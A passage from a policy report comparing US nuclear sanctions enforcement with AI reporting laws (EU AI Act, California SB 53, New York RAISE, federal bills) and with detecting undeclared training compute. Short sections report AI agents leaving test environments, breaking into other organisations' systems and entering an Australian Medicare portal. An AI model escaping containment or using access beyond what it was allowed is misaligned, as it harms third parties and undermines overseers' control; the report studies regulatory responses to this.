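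The 1998 and 1999 waivers also covered the Pressler cut-off, which Bush had triggered against Pakistan in 1990. Hathaway observes that, 17 months after its nuclear tests, Pakistan was in a stronger position under American nuclear law than at any time since 1990. Some other restrictions on Pakistan survived until later in 2001, but they concerned the coup, its debts and missile technology rather than nuclear weapons.

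### Israel

American officials have suspected Israel's programme since 1960. According to Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program confronts a new reality* (2026), a CNN report, American diplomats in an Israeli helicopter that year noticed the Dimona nuclear complex under construction in the Negev desert, and their escort told them it was a textile factory. Israel later let American inspectors into Dimona but did not show them its underground plutonium separation plant. A 2024 Israeli television documentary reported that officials walled off the plant's lift before each visit.

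In 1969 President Richard Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a tacit understanding. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and American administrations do not publicly challenge its undeclared status (Rostampour, 2026, *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*). Outside experts estimate that Israel has about 90 warheads.

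Much of the evidence that Israel has nuclear weapons is public. A 1974 US intelligence estimate, declassified in 2008, concluded that Israel "already has produced nuclear weapons". Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona, gave photographs of weapon components to a British newspaper in 1986. In a German television interview in 2006, the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, listed Israel among the nuclear-armed states.

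No president has made a finding about Israel under the sanctions laws, and whether those laws require one is less clear than critics suggest. None of them penalizes a country simply for possessing a bomb, except the Pressler Amendment, which applies only to Pakistan. The penalties for enrichment and reprocessing transfers cover those after August 1977, and Israel had built its plutonium plant by then. The current penalty for receiving or testing a bomb covers events after the 1994 Act took effect. Israel has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it cannot have violated the treaty's requirement to accept inspections of all its nuclear material.

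The best candidate for a trigger is an event in September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean like that of a small nuclear explosion. A panel appointed by the Carter White House thought a test was unlikely, but many intelligence analysts disagreed, and some suspected Israel. The 1977 law on explosions was in force, and the president could still waive its penalty at the time. A finding would have required proof of a test and of who carried it out.

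In 2016, Grant Smith, who runs a small research institute in Washington, sued without a lawyer and asked a federal court to order the president to determine whether Israel had triggered the sanctions, to stop aid and to recover past payments. Judge Tanya Chutkan dismissed the case in February 2017, Courthouse News reported. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 8 March 2018 in *Grant F. Smith v. United States of America*.

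Smith lost because he lacked standing, meaning that he could not show an injury particular to him. A taxpayer's objection to government spending is not enough, nor is a citizen's wish that officials obey the law. Neither court therefore decided whether the president has a duty to make a finding, or whether Israel had done anything that called for one. Under the ruling, a plaintiff must show a personal injury before a court will examine the president's discretion. It is hard to think of an American whom aid to Israel injures in that way.

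On 4 May 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel had launched against Iran on 28 February, 30 House Democrats led by Joaquin Castro of Texas wrote to the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. They asked what nuclear weapons Israel had, whether it had told Washington when it might use them, and which rules stopped officials from discussing the subject. They argued that the United States openly acknowledges every other country's arsenal, and that it could not form a coherent policy on Iran or Saudi Arabia while it stayed silent about Israel's. Cirincione reproduces the letter in *Time to Stop Pretending Israel Does Not Have Nuclear Weapons*. Castro told CNN that fighting beside an ally without knowing its "red line" for nuclear use was dangerous.

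At a hearing on 3 June, Castro asked Rubio whether Israel has nuclear weapons (Aydogan, 2026, *Rubio dodges Israel nuclear question, pushes for ‘classified’ setting*). Rubio said that "most of the world assesses that they do" but that Israel had never acknowledged it. He called the silence a long-standing feature of American foreign policy and offered a fuller answer in a classified setting.

Defenders of Israel's silence have a serious argument. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that an Israeli announcement could increase the pressure on neighbouring countries to build their own bombs. Joseph Cirincione, a critic of the policy, concedes that ambiguity at first seemed to relieve that pressure on Arab governments. A reader who replied to his article added that Israeli governments now rebuke ministers who mention the weapons, and that some ministers might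 make open threats if the arsenal were official. These arguments depend on the difference between what foreign governments know and what they have to respond to in public. Iran's and Saudi Arabia's leaders already assume that Israel has nuclear weapons, so the silence can't affect their military planning much, though it may spare them some domestic pressure.

The letter did not call for sanctions. Its signatories pointed out that Congress had passed exemptions for India and Pakistan, and offered to legislate again if disclosure would "implicate U.S. laws concerning nonproliferation". The harsh, automatic penalty had given officials a reason not to disclose, and the signatories were ready to remove it first. Israel may lose the aid without any finding about its bombs. In early November, Donald Trump said that the United States might end nearly $4 billion in military aid to Israel at the end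 of the year because Israel no longer needed it.

### South Korea and Iran

IAEA inspectors report to the director general, who reports to a Board of Governors drawn from 35 member states. The agency's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions on any country. Like the American president, the Board must first decide that the triggering event has occurred.

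In August 2004, soon after a new agreement widened its duty to report, South Korea told the IAEA that government scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring the work. The scientists had made about 200 milligrams, with an average enrichment of around 10 per cent and a peak of 77 per cent. Inspectors also found that researchers had separated a small quantity of plutonium in 1982 and produced undeclared uranium metal in the 1980s. The IAEA estimates that a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, more than 100,000 times the weight of the laser sample.

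On 26 November 2004, the Board's chair announced its conclusion that the failure to report was of "serious concern", but that the quantities were not significant, there was no indication that the experiments had continued, and South Korea had cooperated. The Board did not find the country non-compliant or report it to the Security Council, and the United States imposed no sanctions.

Iran's case began in August 2002, when an exile group revealed a large underground enrichment plant at Natanz. By November 2003, the IAEA's director general had reported that Iran had concealed parts of its programme for about 18 years. The Board strongly deplored this but did not find Iran non-compliant, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran to get it to suspend enrichment. In August 2005 Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. The Board then found Iran non-compliant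 on 24 September, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and voted on 4 February 2006 to report it to the Security Council. The Council imposed sanctions that December. It lifted them under the 2015 nuclear agreement, and they returned in 2025.

The two breaches differed greatly in scale, and that alone could justify different treatment. Iran was building an industrial plant with a secret supply network, and it answered inspectors late and incompletely. South Korea had carried out a few laboratory experiments and reported them, though only after an agreement made them harder to hide. Still, the statute has no exception for small breaches, and both countries broke the same kind of duty by enriching uranium without declaring it. The Board treated the size of the breach and the offender's later conduct as reasons not to make the finding. It could have made the finding and then taken them into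 account in its response.

In March 2004, the Board had found Libya non-compliant, praised its cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council for information only. Libya had renounced a secret weapons programme three months earlier and let inspectors in. The Board's approach kept the record accurate without punishing a country that had confessed, and it would have suited South Korea too. The Board may have avoided finding South Korea non-compliant because of its alliances, but the small quantities of nuclear material involved make that hard to prove.

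Iran's case also suggests that findings do not depend on evidence alone. The Board knew of the main breaches in November 2003, but it used the prospect of a finding as leverage in negotiations and made the finding only when they broke down 22 months later.

### Visibility or strategic need

| Episode | How the evidence came out | How much Washington needed the country | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
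| Pakistan, 1979 | Intelligence | Somewhat, as Iran collapsed | Aid ended |
| Pakistan, 1981 to 1989 | Intelligence and press reports | Greatly, for the Afghan war | Aid continued under a waiver and yearly certificates |
| Pakistan, January 1988 | A criminal trial | Greatly | A finding, with an immediate waiver |
| Pakistan, 1990 | Intelligence | Less, after the Soviet withdrawal | Aid ended |
| India and Pakistan, 1998 | Announced tests | Little | Sanctions within two days, relief from July |
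| India and Pakistan, September 2001 | Already public | Greatly, above all Pakistan | Remaining nuclear sanctions waived |
| Israel | Leaks, declassified papers and hints | Greatly | No finding |
| South Korea, 2004 | Its own admission | Greatly, as an ally | No finding of non-compliance |
| Iran, 2005 and 2006 | An exile group, then inspectors | Not at all | Finding, then sanctions |

Visibility explains the speed of the 1998 sanctions better than strategic need does. Clinton had been trying to improve relations with India, but he signed the finding in two days because nobody could have believed a denial. Visibility also explains the finding of January 1988. Pakistani purchasing had been an internal matter for years, but after a jury convicted a buyer, the administration could no longer treat the facts as uncertain, and it made the finding Adelman had wanted six months earlier.

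But visibility does not explain the actions against Pakistan in 1979 and 1990. Both times the president acted on secret evidence that he could have called inconclusive, as his own officials had in 1979. Visibility also does not explain why South Korea's public admission led to no finding, although the tiny quantities could.

Pakistan's certificates before 1990 are the hardest case to explain by visibility. The Pressler Amendment removed the need for an official to volunteer a finding, since aid would stop unless the president signed a certificate. If that need was why penalties lapsed, the change should have solved the problem, but presidents kept signing until 1990. Reagan signed even in 1987, after his own arms control director had argued that Pakistan was past the enrichment limit.

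The visibility of the evidence limited a president's choices, but he chose among them according to strategic need. If Pakistan had tested a device in 1987, no president could have signed the certification. Secrecy made it possible for Reagan to sign, and the Afghan war was his reason for doing so.

The timing only roughly fits the view that the Afghan war kept the aid going. If the war had been the only reason, Bush might have stopped the aid in October 1989, eight months after the Soviet withdrawal, but he signed the certificate once more. The American-backed resistance was still fighting the Soviet-installed government in Kabul, so the United States still needed Pakistan's help, though less than before. By October 1990 Pakistan's nuclear programme had also advanced, which gave Bush a reason unrelated to Afghanistan to refuse the certificate. Because both changes happened in the same period,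 we can't tell from the record which mattered more.

The yearly certificate delayed the penalty for Pakistan, perhaps for several years, but it also brought that delay to an end. Once Bush judged that Pakistan had a bomb, he had no waiver he could use to avoid the penalty. Hathaway writes that the executive branch was never happy about being forced to act in 1990. By contrast, nobody has to sign a certificate for Israel, and six decades have passed without a finding.

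Strategic need is a flawed explanation because it can be stretched to fit any case. The wheat vote of July 1998 had nothing to do with security, and neither did much of the pressure for the Brownback waivers. If "need" includes farm exports and campaign donations, every sanction Congress lifted counts as evidence for it, and no case could count against it. The explanation is more useful if it is kept for cases like Afghanistan and domestic interests are treated as a separate cause. Those interests mattered mostly after the finding, when Congress had to decide how long the penalty would last.

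Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, dispute the premise that the United States left the spared countries unrestrained. They used declassified documents and interviews to re-examine American policy towards Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. In all three cases, they argue, the United States first tried to prevent the country from getting the bomb. When that failed, it negotiated limits: no nuclear tests, no public declaration, no finished weapons or no transfers to other countries. On this view, Washington was still pursuing its aims through private bargains when it withheld the statutory penalty.

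This is a useful correction, but it does not show that the bargains worked as well as the penalties would have. Israel and Pakistan built weapons, and Pakistan went past the enrichment limit without losing its aid. The limit on transfers failed badly, as Khan's network sold weapons technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and American officials learned its full extent only in the early 2000s. A review of Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* is harsher than the 2015 article. It describes the deals as a "blind eye" in return for not testing, which put strategic and commercial interests ahead of non-proliferation.

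The bargains also explain why visibility and strategic need are hard to separate. Washington asked the countries it most wanted to keep as partners to promise not to test or declare a weapon, which meant keeping the trigger for penalties hidden. The secrecy was therefore partly a result of Washington's need for these countries. A penalty that applies only to visible events gives the offender a reason to hide violations, and gives an enforcing government that values the offender's help a reason to help hide them.

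The same thing could happen with an AI developer. Suppose the hypothetical company with an unreported model had let a defence ministry use it during the 180 days. The government would have known about the model and benefited from the silence, much as Reagan's did in 1987. If the defence minister also had to make the finding, he would have a strong reason to call the evidence inconclusive. An independent regulator would have less reason to do so. A trigger based on the amount of training compute would also leave less to argue about than one based on what the company "possesses".

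Legislators could also make it easier for outsiders to sue. Smith failed partly because he could not identify any information that the law entitled him to. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), by contrast, the Supreme Court let a group of voters challenge an agency's refusal to make a finding about a lobbying organisation, because the finding would have obliged the organisation to publish its accounts. If an AI law required developers to publish their training reports, a plaintiff who was denied a report would have the same kind of injury. If developers had to send the reports only to a regulator, a plaintiff would probably be in Smith's position.

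## What current AI laws punish

A law on AI training can punish a developer for failing to report something, reporting it falsely, or carrying out training that the law forbids. The American nuclear statutes mostly punish forbidden acts, such as testing a bomb, which the government learns of through intelligence, inspections or seismometers. AI laws depend far more on what developers report about themselves. The four most relevant laws are the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

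The European and Californian laws are already in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The table leaves out Illinois, whose legislators followed California's model.

| Law | Who has duties | What they must disclose | Deadline | Who acts on a breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | That a model is above the threshold; serious incidents | Two weeks for the threshold; 2 to 15 days for most incidents, under a voluntary code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
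| California SB 53 | Developers that have begun to train a model of 10^26 FLOP or more, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A safety framework; risks from internal use; critical safety incidents; a report at release | Every three months for internal use; 15 days or 24 hours for incidents | State attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with a more detailed framework | 72 hours for incidents | State attorney general, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

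### The European two-week notice

The AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A provider is a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" and adds further duties.

One of these is a notice to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the July 2026 consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must send it without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached the estimate.

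Article 55 adds duties to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaches any of these duties intentionally or through negligence.

It is less clear whether a company owes the notice before it markets the model. One argument for an early duty is that the two weeks can begin when a provider learns that a model *will* pass the threshold. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the head of the Act, also says that companies allocate compute far enough ahead to know the total before training ends. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate their compute before the main pre-training run starts and, if the estimate is above 10^25, to send the notice within two weeks.

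The argument against an early duty is that a company with an unreleased model is not yet a provider and has no obligations to the Commission. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before that point from the whole Act.

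The duty to notify probably begins before release for a company that means to sell the model in the EU. If it began only at release, the law's words about learning in advance would hardly ever matter. The Commission applied this reading when the rules took effect in August 2025. It expected notice within two weeks from companies that had trained such a model, or were training or planning one, "with a view to placing the model on the market". But the Commission's guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

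A company that says it has no plans to release a model therefore has a real defence, and to overcome it the Commission would need evidence of what the company intended. American presidents faced a similar problem under the Solarz Amendment, which required them to decide what a country meant to do with smuggled goods.

The defence is weaker if the company uses the model for more than research. The Commission treats a model as on the market once the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Dublin would meet this test, but one that used it only to prove theorems would not. It is unclear whether using a model to write much of the code for a product sold in Europe would meet it, because the guidelines do not explain how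 much help makes a model "essential".

### The invented case in Europe

If the hypothetical developer's run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP took 100 days at a steady rate, the model passed 10^25 FLOP on the fourth day, and its 180 days of internal use ended on day 280.

If the company planned to sell the model in the EU, it knew before the first day that the run would pass the threshold. The notice was then due by day 14 at the latest, so by day 280 it was at least 266 days late. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's $20 billion turnover, which is $600 million.

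If the company meant to keep the model for its own research, and did so, it probably owed no notice and faces no fine. If it changed its mind on day 150 and began using the model to run a European service, the notice was due by day 164. The maximum fine for the same 180 days without notice is either zero or $600 million, depending on what the company planned and how it used the model.

The Commission has a good deal of freedom in deciding whether a breach has occurred. If it discovers a model it was not notified of, Article 52 allows but does not require it to designate the model as one with systemic risk. It may also fine the provider, and has no deadline for deciding. The same gap let American presidents avoid findings about countries they wanted to protect.

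The Commission, however, has less freedom to forgive, and cannot waive a duty for foreign policy reasons. A provider can argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a dangerous model safe. When it finds an unreported model, it treats the duties as having applied since the model passed the threshold, so a company cannot delay them by staying silent.

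Outsiders can do little to start a case. The Act lets companies that build products on a provider's model complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but a model that only its developer uses has no such customers. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. A journalist or rival could see that a released model is missing from the list, but wouldn't know to look for a secret one.

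### Internal use in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). A company has duties under the law once it has begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The hypothetical developer was therefore a frontier developer from the first day of the run, and its revenue above $500 million made it a "large" one.

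Even so, it did not have to tell anyone about the run. The law requires a report about a particular model only when the developer makes that model available to someone else.

The duty that comes closest requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a few specified ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

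Because SB 53 requires a summary of "any" assessment, a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. Another duty in the law partly closes this gap. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. If the developer commits in its framework to an assessment before it uses a model extensively, skipping the assessment is itself a violation. A vaguer framework would leave the developer more room to skip it.

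The hypothetical developer began using its model internally on day 100. On a three-month schedule, the first summary was due by about day 190 and the second by about day 280. If the company had assessed the risk and kept the results to itself, it committed its first offence around day 190 and may have committed a second by the end, each with a maximum penalty of $1 million. A company that had never published a framework would have been in breach from the start of training, although a developer of this size would probably have published one for earlier models.

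The summary also contains less than the European notice, since it must cover risk but not the size of the training run. The state keeps it confidential, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 without the public knowing that the model exists.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes this approach as deliberate. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. This is a sensible way to learn about risks that companies are willing to discuss, but it works much less well when a company chooses to say nothing, because officials have no claim to check.

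### New York and Illinois

From 1 January 2027, New York's law would treat the hypothetical case in much the same way. Kodama and Chen describe it as very similar to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 inspired the laws in both New York and Illinois. A developer that stayed silent throughout 2026 and released its model that December would break neither law by its silence. A developer still using the model internally in 2027 would have to meet the new duties from the start of that year.

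New York legislators already want to go further. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes the proposed RAISE Act 2.0, which would set fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. The bill would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. It would require these developers to undergo yearly outside audits and file quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out themselves. A senior officer would have to certify the company's filings.

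The last of these resembles the Pressler Amendment's certificate, but an officer who signs for a company is easier to hold to account than the president was. The president had an interest in signing for Pakistan and would not go to prison if he was wrong. The quarterly reports might also expose an unreleased model, since developers are likely to use their best model for their own research.

### False reports and forbidden training

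Developers can also report inaccurate information, on purpose or by accident. The Commission allows for honest mistakes by accepting an estimate if the provider believes the true figure lies within 30% of the one it reports. A provider that estimated 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold, without having lied. It would still have to track its compute use during training and notify the Commission if the total exceeded the threshold.

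The rules on what to count leave more room for dishonesty. If a company generates 100 examples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It need not count failed experiments, safety tests, or the training of a separate model that scores answers. A developer close to the threshold could lower its total by labeling part of its work as an experiment. Someone would need the company's records to prove the label false, and whether outsiders can check such records is a technical question.

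The Commission can also fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its questions. This may be easier to enforce than the duty to notify, because the Commission chooses the question and has the answer in writing.

California's rule on false statements is narrower. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. An understated compute figure would not obviously count as either. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

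These laws barely address the third offence, forbidden training. The EU bans certain uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, but the bans apply to selling and using systems, not to training them. After training, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model from the market, and can fine a provider that disobeys, but it cannot punish the training itself.

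SB 53 comes closer because it requires a company to keep the promises in its own framework. For example, if a framework commits the developer to stop training when tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer breaks the law by continuing after such a result. But the company can change its framework, provided that it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It can also limit its legal risk under this requirement by promising little in the first place.

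In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that would have required developers to meet safety conditions before they began training, including the ability to shut a model down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals have failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do have become law. Reporting duties were easier to pass for this reason, but they are also the easiest for a secretive developer to ignore.

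| Law | Failing to report | Reporting falsely | Training what is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Punishable for a model above 10^25 FLOP that the company means to sell in the EU or already uses to serve people there | Punishable, including misleading answers to the Commission | No ban on training; the Commission can order a model off the market |
| California SB 53 | Punishable for frameworks, incidents and summaries of internal risk, but not for the run itself | Punishable for statements about catastrophic risk or about following the framework | Punishable only where the developer's own framework rules it out |
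| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |

### Late notice of an incident

One of OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the Australian government only after a delay. The deadlines in these laws could make such a delay illegal, but only if the law in question counts the event as an incident and requires a report to the right authority.

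California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report an incident. Reportable incidents are mostly those involving death, injury or a catastrophe. An intrusion that hurt nobody would qualify only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and this made a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The report would go to the California Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to pass it on to the Australian government. When lives are in immediate danger, the developer must instead alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be Australian, but access to an insurance portal would rarely put lives in such danger.

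In Europe the deadlines come from a code of practice that companies may sign to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta has declined. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

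The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches seems to apply to the Medicare case, but the Commission's guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" and give theft of the model as the main example, which most naturally means an attack on the developer. If the developer's own model attacks somebody else, the event may have to qualify as harm to people's rights or as disruption of infrastructure. The guidelines also mention cyberattacks, so the Commission could argue for the wider meaning. Either way, OpenAI would report to the AI Office in Brussels.

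New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would help only if the event counted as an incident there, and the report would go only to New York authorities. OpenAI could therefore have reported on time under all of these laws without informing the Australian government. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their AI agents enter without permission. Data-breach laws already impose a similar duty to notify people whose records leak.

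### Enforcement so far

The AI Act's rules for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for testing and require corrective measures (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also impose fines. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

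The Commission had used these powers by 26 August, when Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies had received formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives a later date, 29 August, for the first requests.

The later date is probably that of the announcement. It was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), an AFP report, dates a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for digital policy, to that weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests to the press on Tuesday 1 September.

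Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq reports more than 30 copyright requests, but that figure may be the total for both groups.

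The Commission's safety questions followed incidents that summer. In July, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

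None of the reported questions concerned models that a company had trained without notifying the Commission, so no case has yet tested the two-week notice. This is understandable given the summer's events, and an authority can more easily question companies about models it knows about.

A request for information comes before any formal investigation. As of 9 September, the European Commission had announced neither an investigation nor a fine. It is in no hurry to punish providers, and describes technical dialogues with them as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board similarly put off a finding on Iran for nearly two years while negotiations continued. Talks may well produce better safety practices than fines would, but a company that has concealed a model is unlikely to mention it in them.

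California's law has been in force longer, but officials are still working out how to apply it. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues were advising the state on which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

### Federal law in the United States

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty that would have covered the hypothetical run. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies had to report current and planned training, who held the weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. They also had to report very large computing clusters.

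Under Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a developer planning a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have had to report it whether or not it meant to sell the model. Unlike in Europe, the developer could not have avoided this duty by keeping the model off the market. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which punishes wilful refusal to supply information with a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final.

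The order shows how easily a reporting duty can end when it depends on an executive order. Congress has not replaced the duty. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), dated 3 August, lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, as the only enacted law among the federal AI measures it follows.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much harsher law in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, their bill would set up a federal programme to evaluate models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that failed to take part, or released a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.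 The hypothetical company would owe at least $180 million for 180 days if its absence from the programme counted as a violation throughout. The duty to hand over material would matter less, because officials would need to know about a model before they could request its weights.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, follows the Californian model but adds daily fines. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also create a public register of developers, but not of training runs.

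The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the bill's test based on development spending, which is meant to cover companies with large budgets and little revenue. According to the post, the bill also cuts the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, from 15 days in an earlier House draft. Both are improvements on SB 53, but a company that failed to assess its internal risks could still argue that it had nothing to report.

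Another 2026 bill would fine a company for refusing to give the National Security Agency access to a model. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the guidance that the agency's tests would produce. Companies would also have to register a model before putting it on the market. Neither rule would apply to a model kept inside the company.

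Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed another bill in September 2026, with reported penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting 180 days would cost up to $45 million.

Meanwhile, Senate leaders were negotiating a law that might impose a "duty of care". Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September that this duty would require companies to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government might also gain the power to block a model's release, though a company could challenge the decision in court. Three days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand evidence of reasonable precautions and send in auditors. A duty of care would make careless conduct an offence even if the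 company had filed every report, but nobody had yet settled what "reasonable" would mean.

Trump said on the same day that existing powers were adequate, which suggests that he would not sign such a bill. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord instead. The Associated Press reported that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. A signatory that hid a training run would face no legal penalty under the accord, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

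Some federal proposals would also weaken state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a House draft from June, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models. The Senate proposal would stop states from enforcing their laws on certain risks, such as AI help with nuclear or biological weapons. If Congress passed such a provision without a strong federal reporting duty, developers might have to tell American authorities less than California requires now. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

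## Finding training that nobody declared

A regulator cannot fine a company for a missing report until it learns that a report was due. If the training took place in a data centre the authorities already know about, where the run is one job among many, officials have to work out what the chips are doing from job records, power meters and network traffic. If they don't know the site exists, they first have to find it, using satellite images, chip sales records and the accounts of people who have worked there.

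Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three sub-problems:

- *Preventing escape*: making sure that monitored chips do not carry out a forbidden run.
- *Preventing uncontrolled acquisition*: making sure that newly made chips go only to monitored sites.
- *Detecting hidden capacity*: finding existing chips at sites that nobody monitors.

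One review of eight sets of proposals for AI treaties found that they pay more attention to preventing escape than to either of the other two issues it considered. The reviewers expect inspectors to keep control of monitored and new chips even if dangerous models come to need much less compute. They think enforcement would fail first in the search for hidden capacity, because a smaller site leaves fewer traces. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, so legal or commercial obstacles could defeat a treaty sooner.

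### Training in a known data centre

Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The hypothetical developer would therefore probably rent its chips from a company that would have billing records.

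Those records can rule out many customers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests multiplying the peak speed of a customer's chips by the time it had them and their average rate of use. This gives an upper limit on what the customer could have trained. A customer that had 5,000 H100s for 30 days and ran them at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second per chip could have reached about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the European threshold, so the regulator can rule that customer out. At the same rate of use, a customer with 100,000 H100s for 100 days could have reached 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for the hypothetical run.

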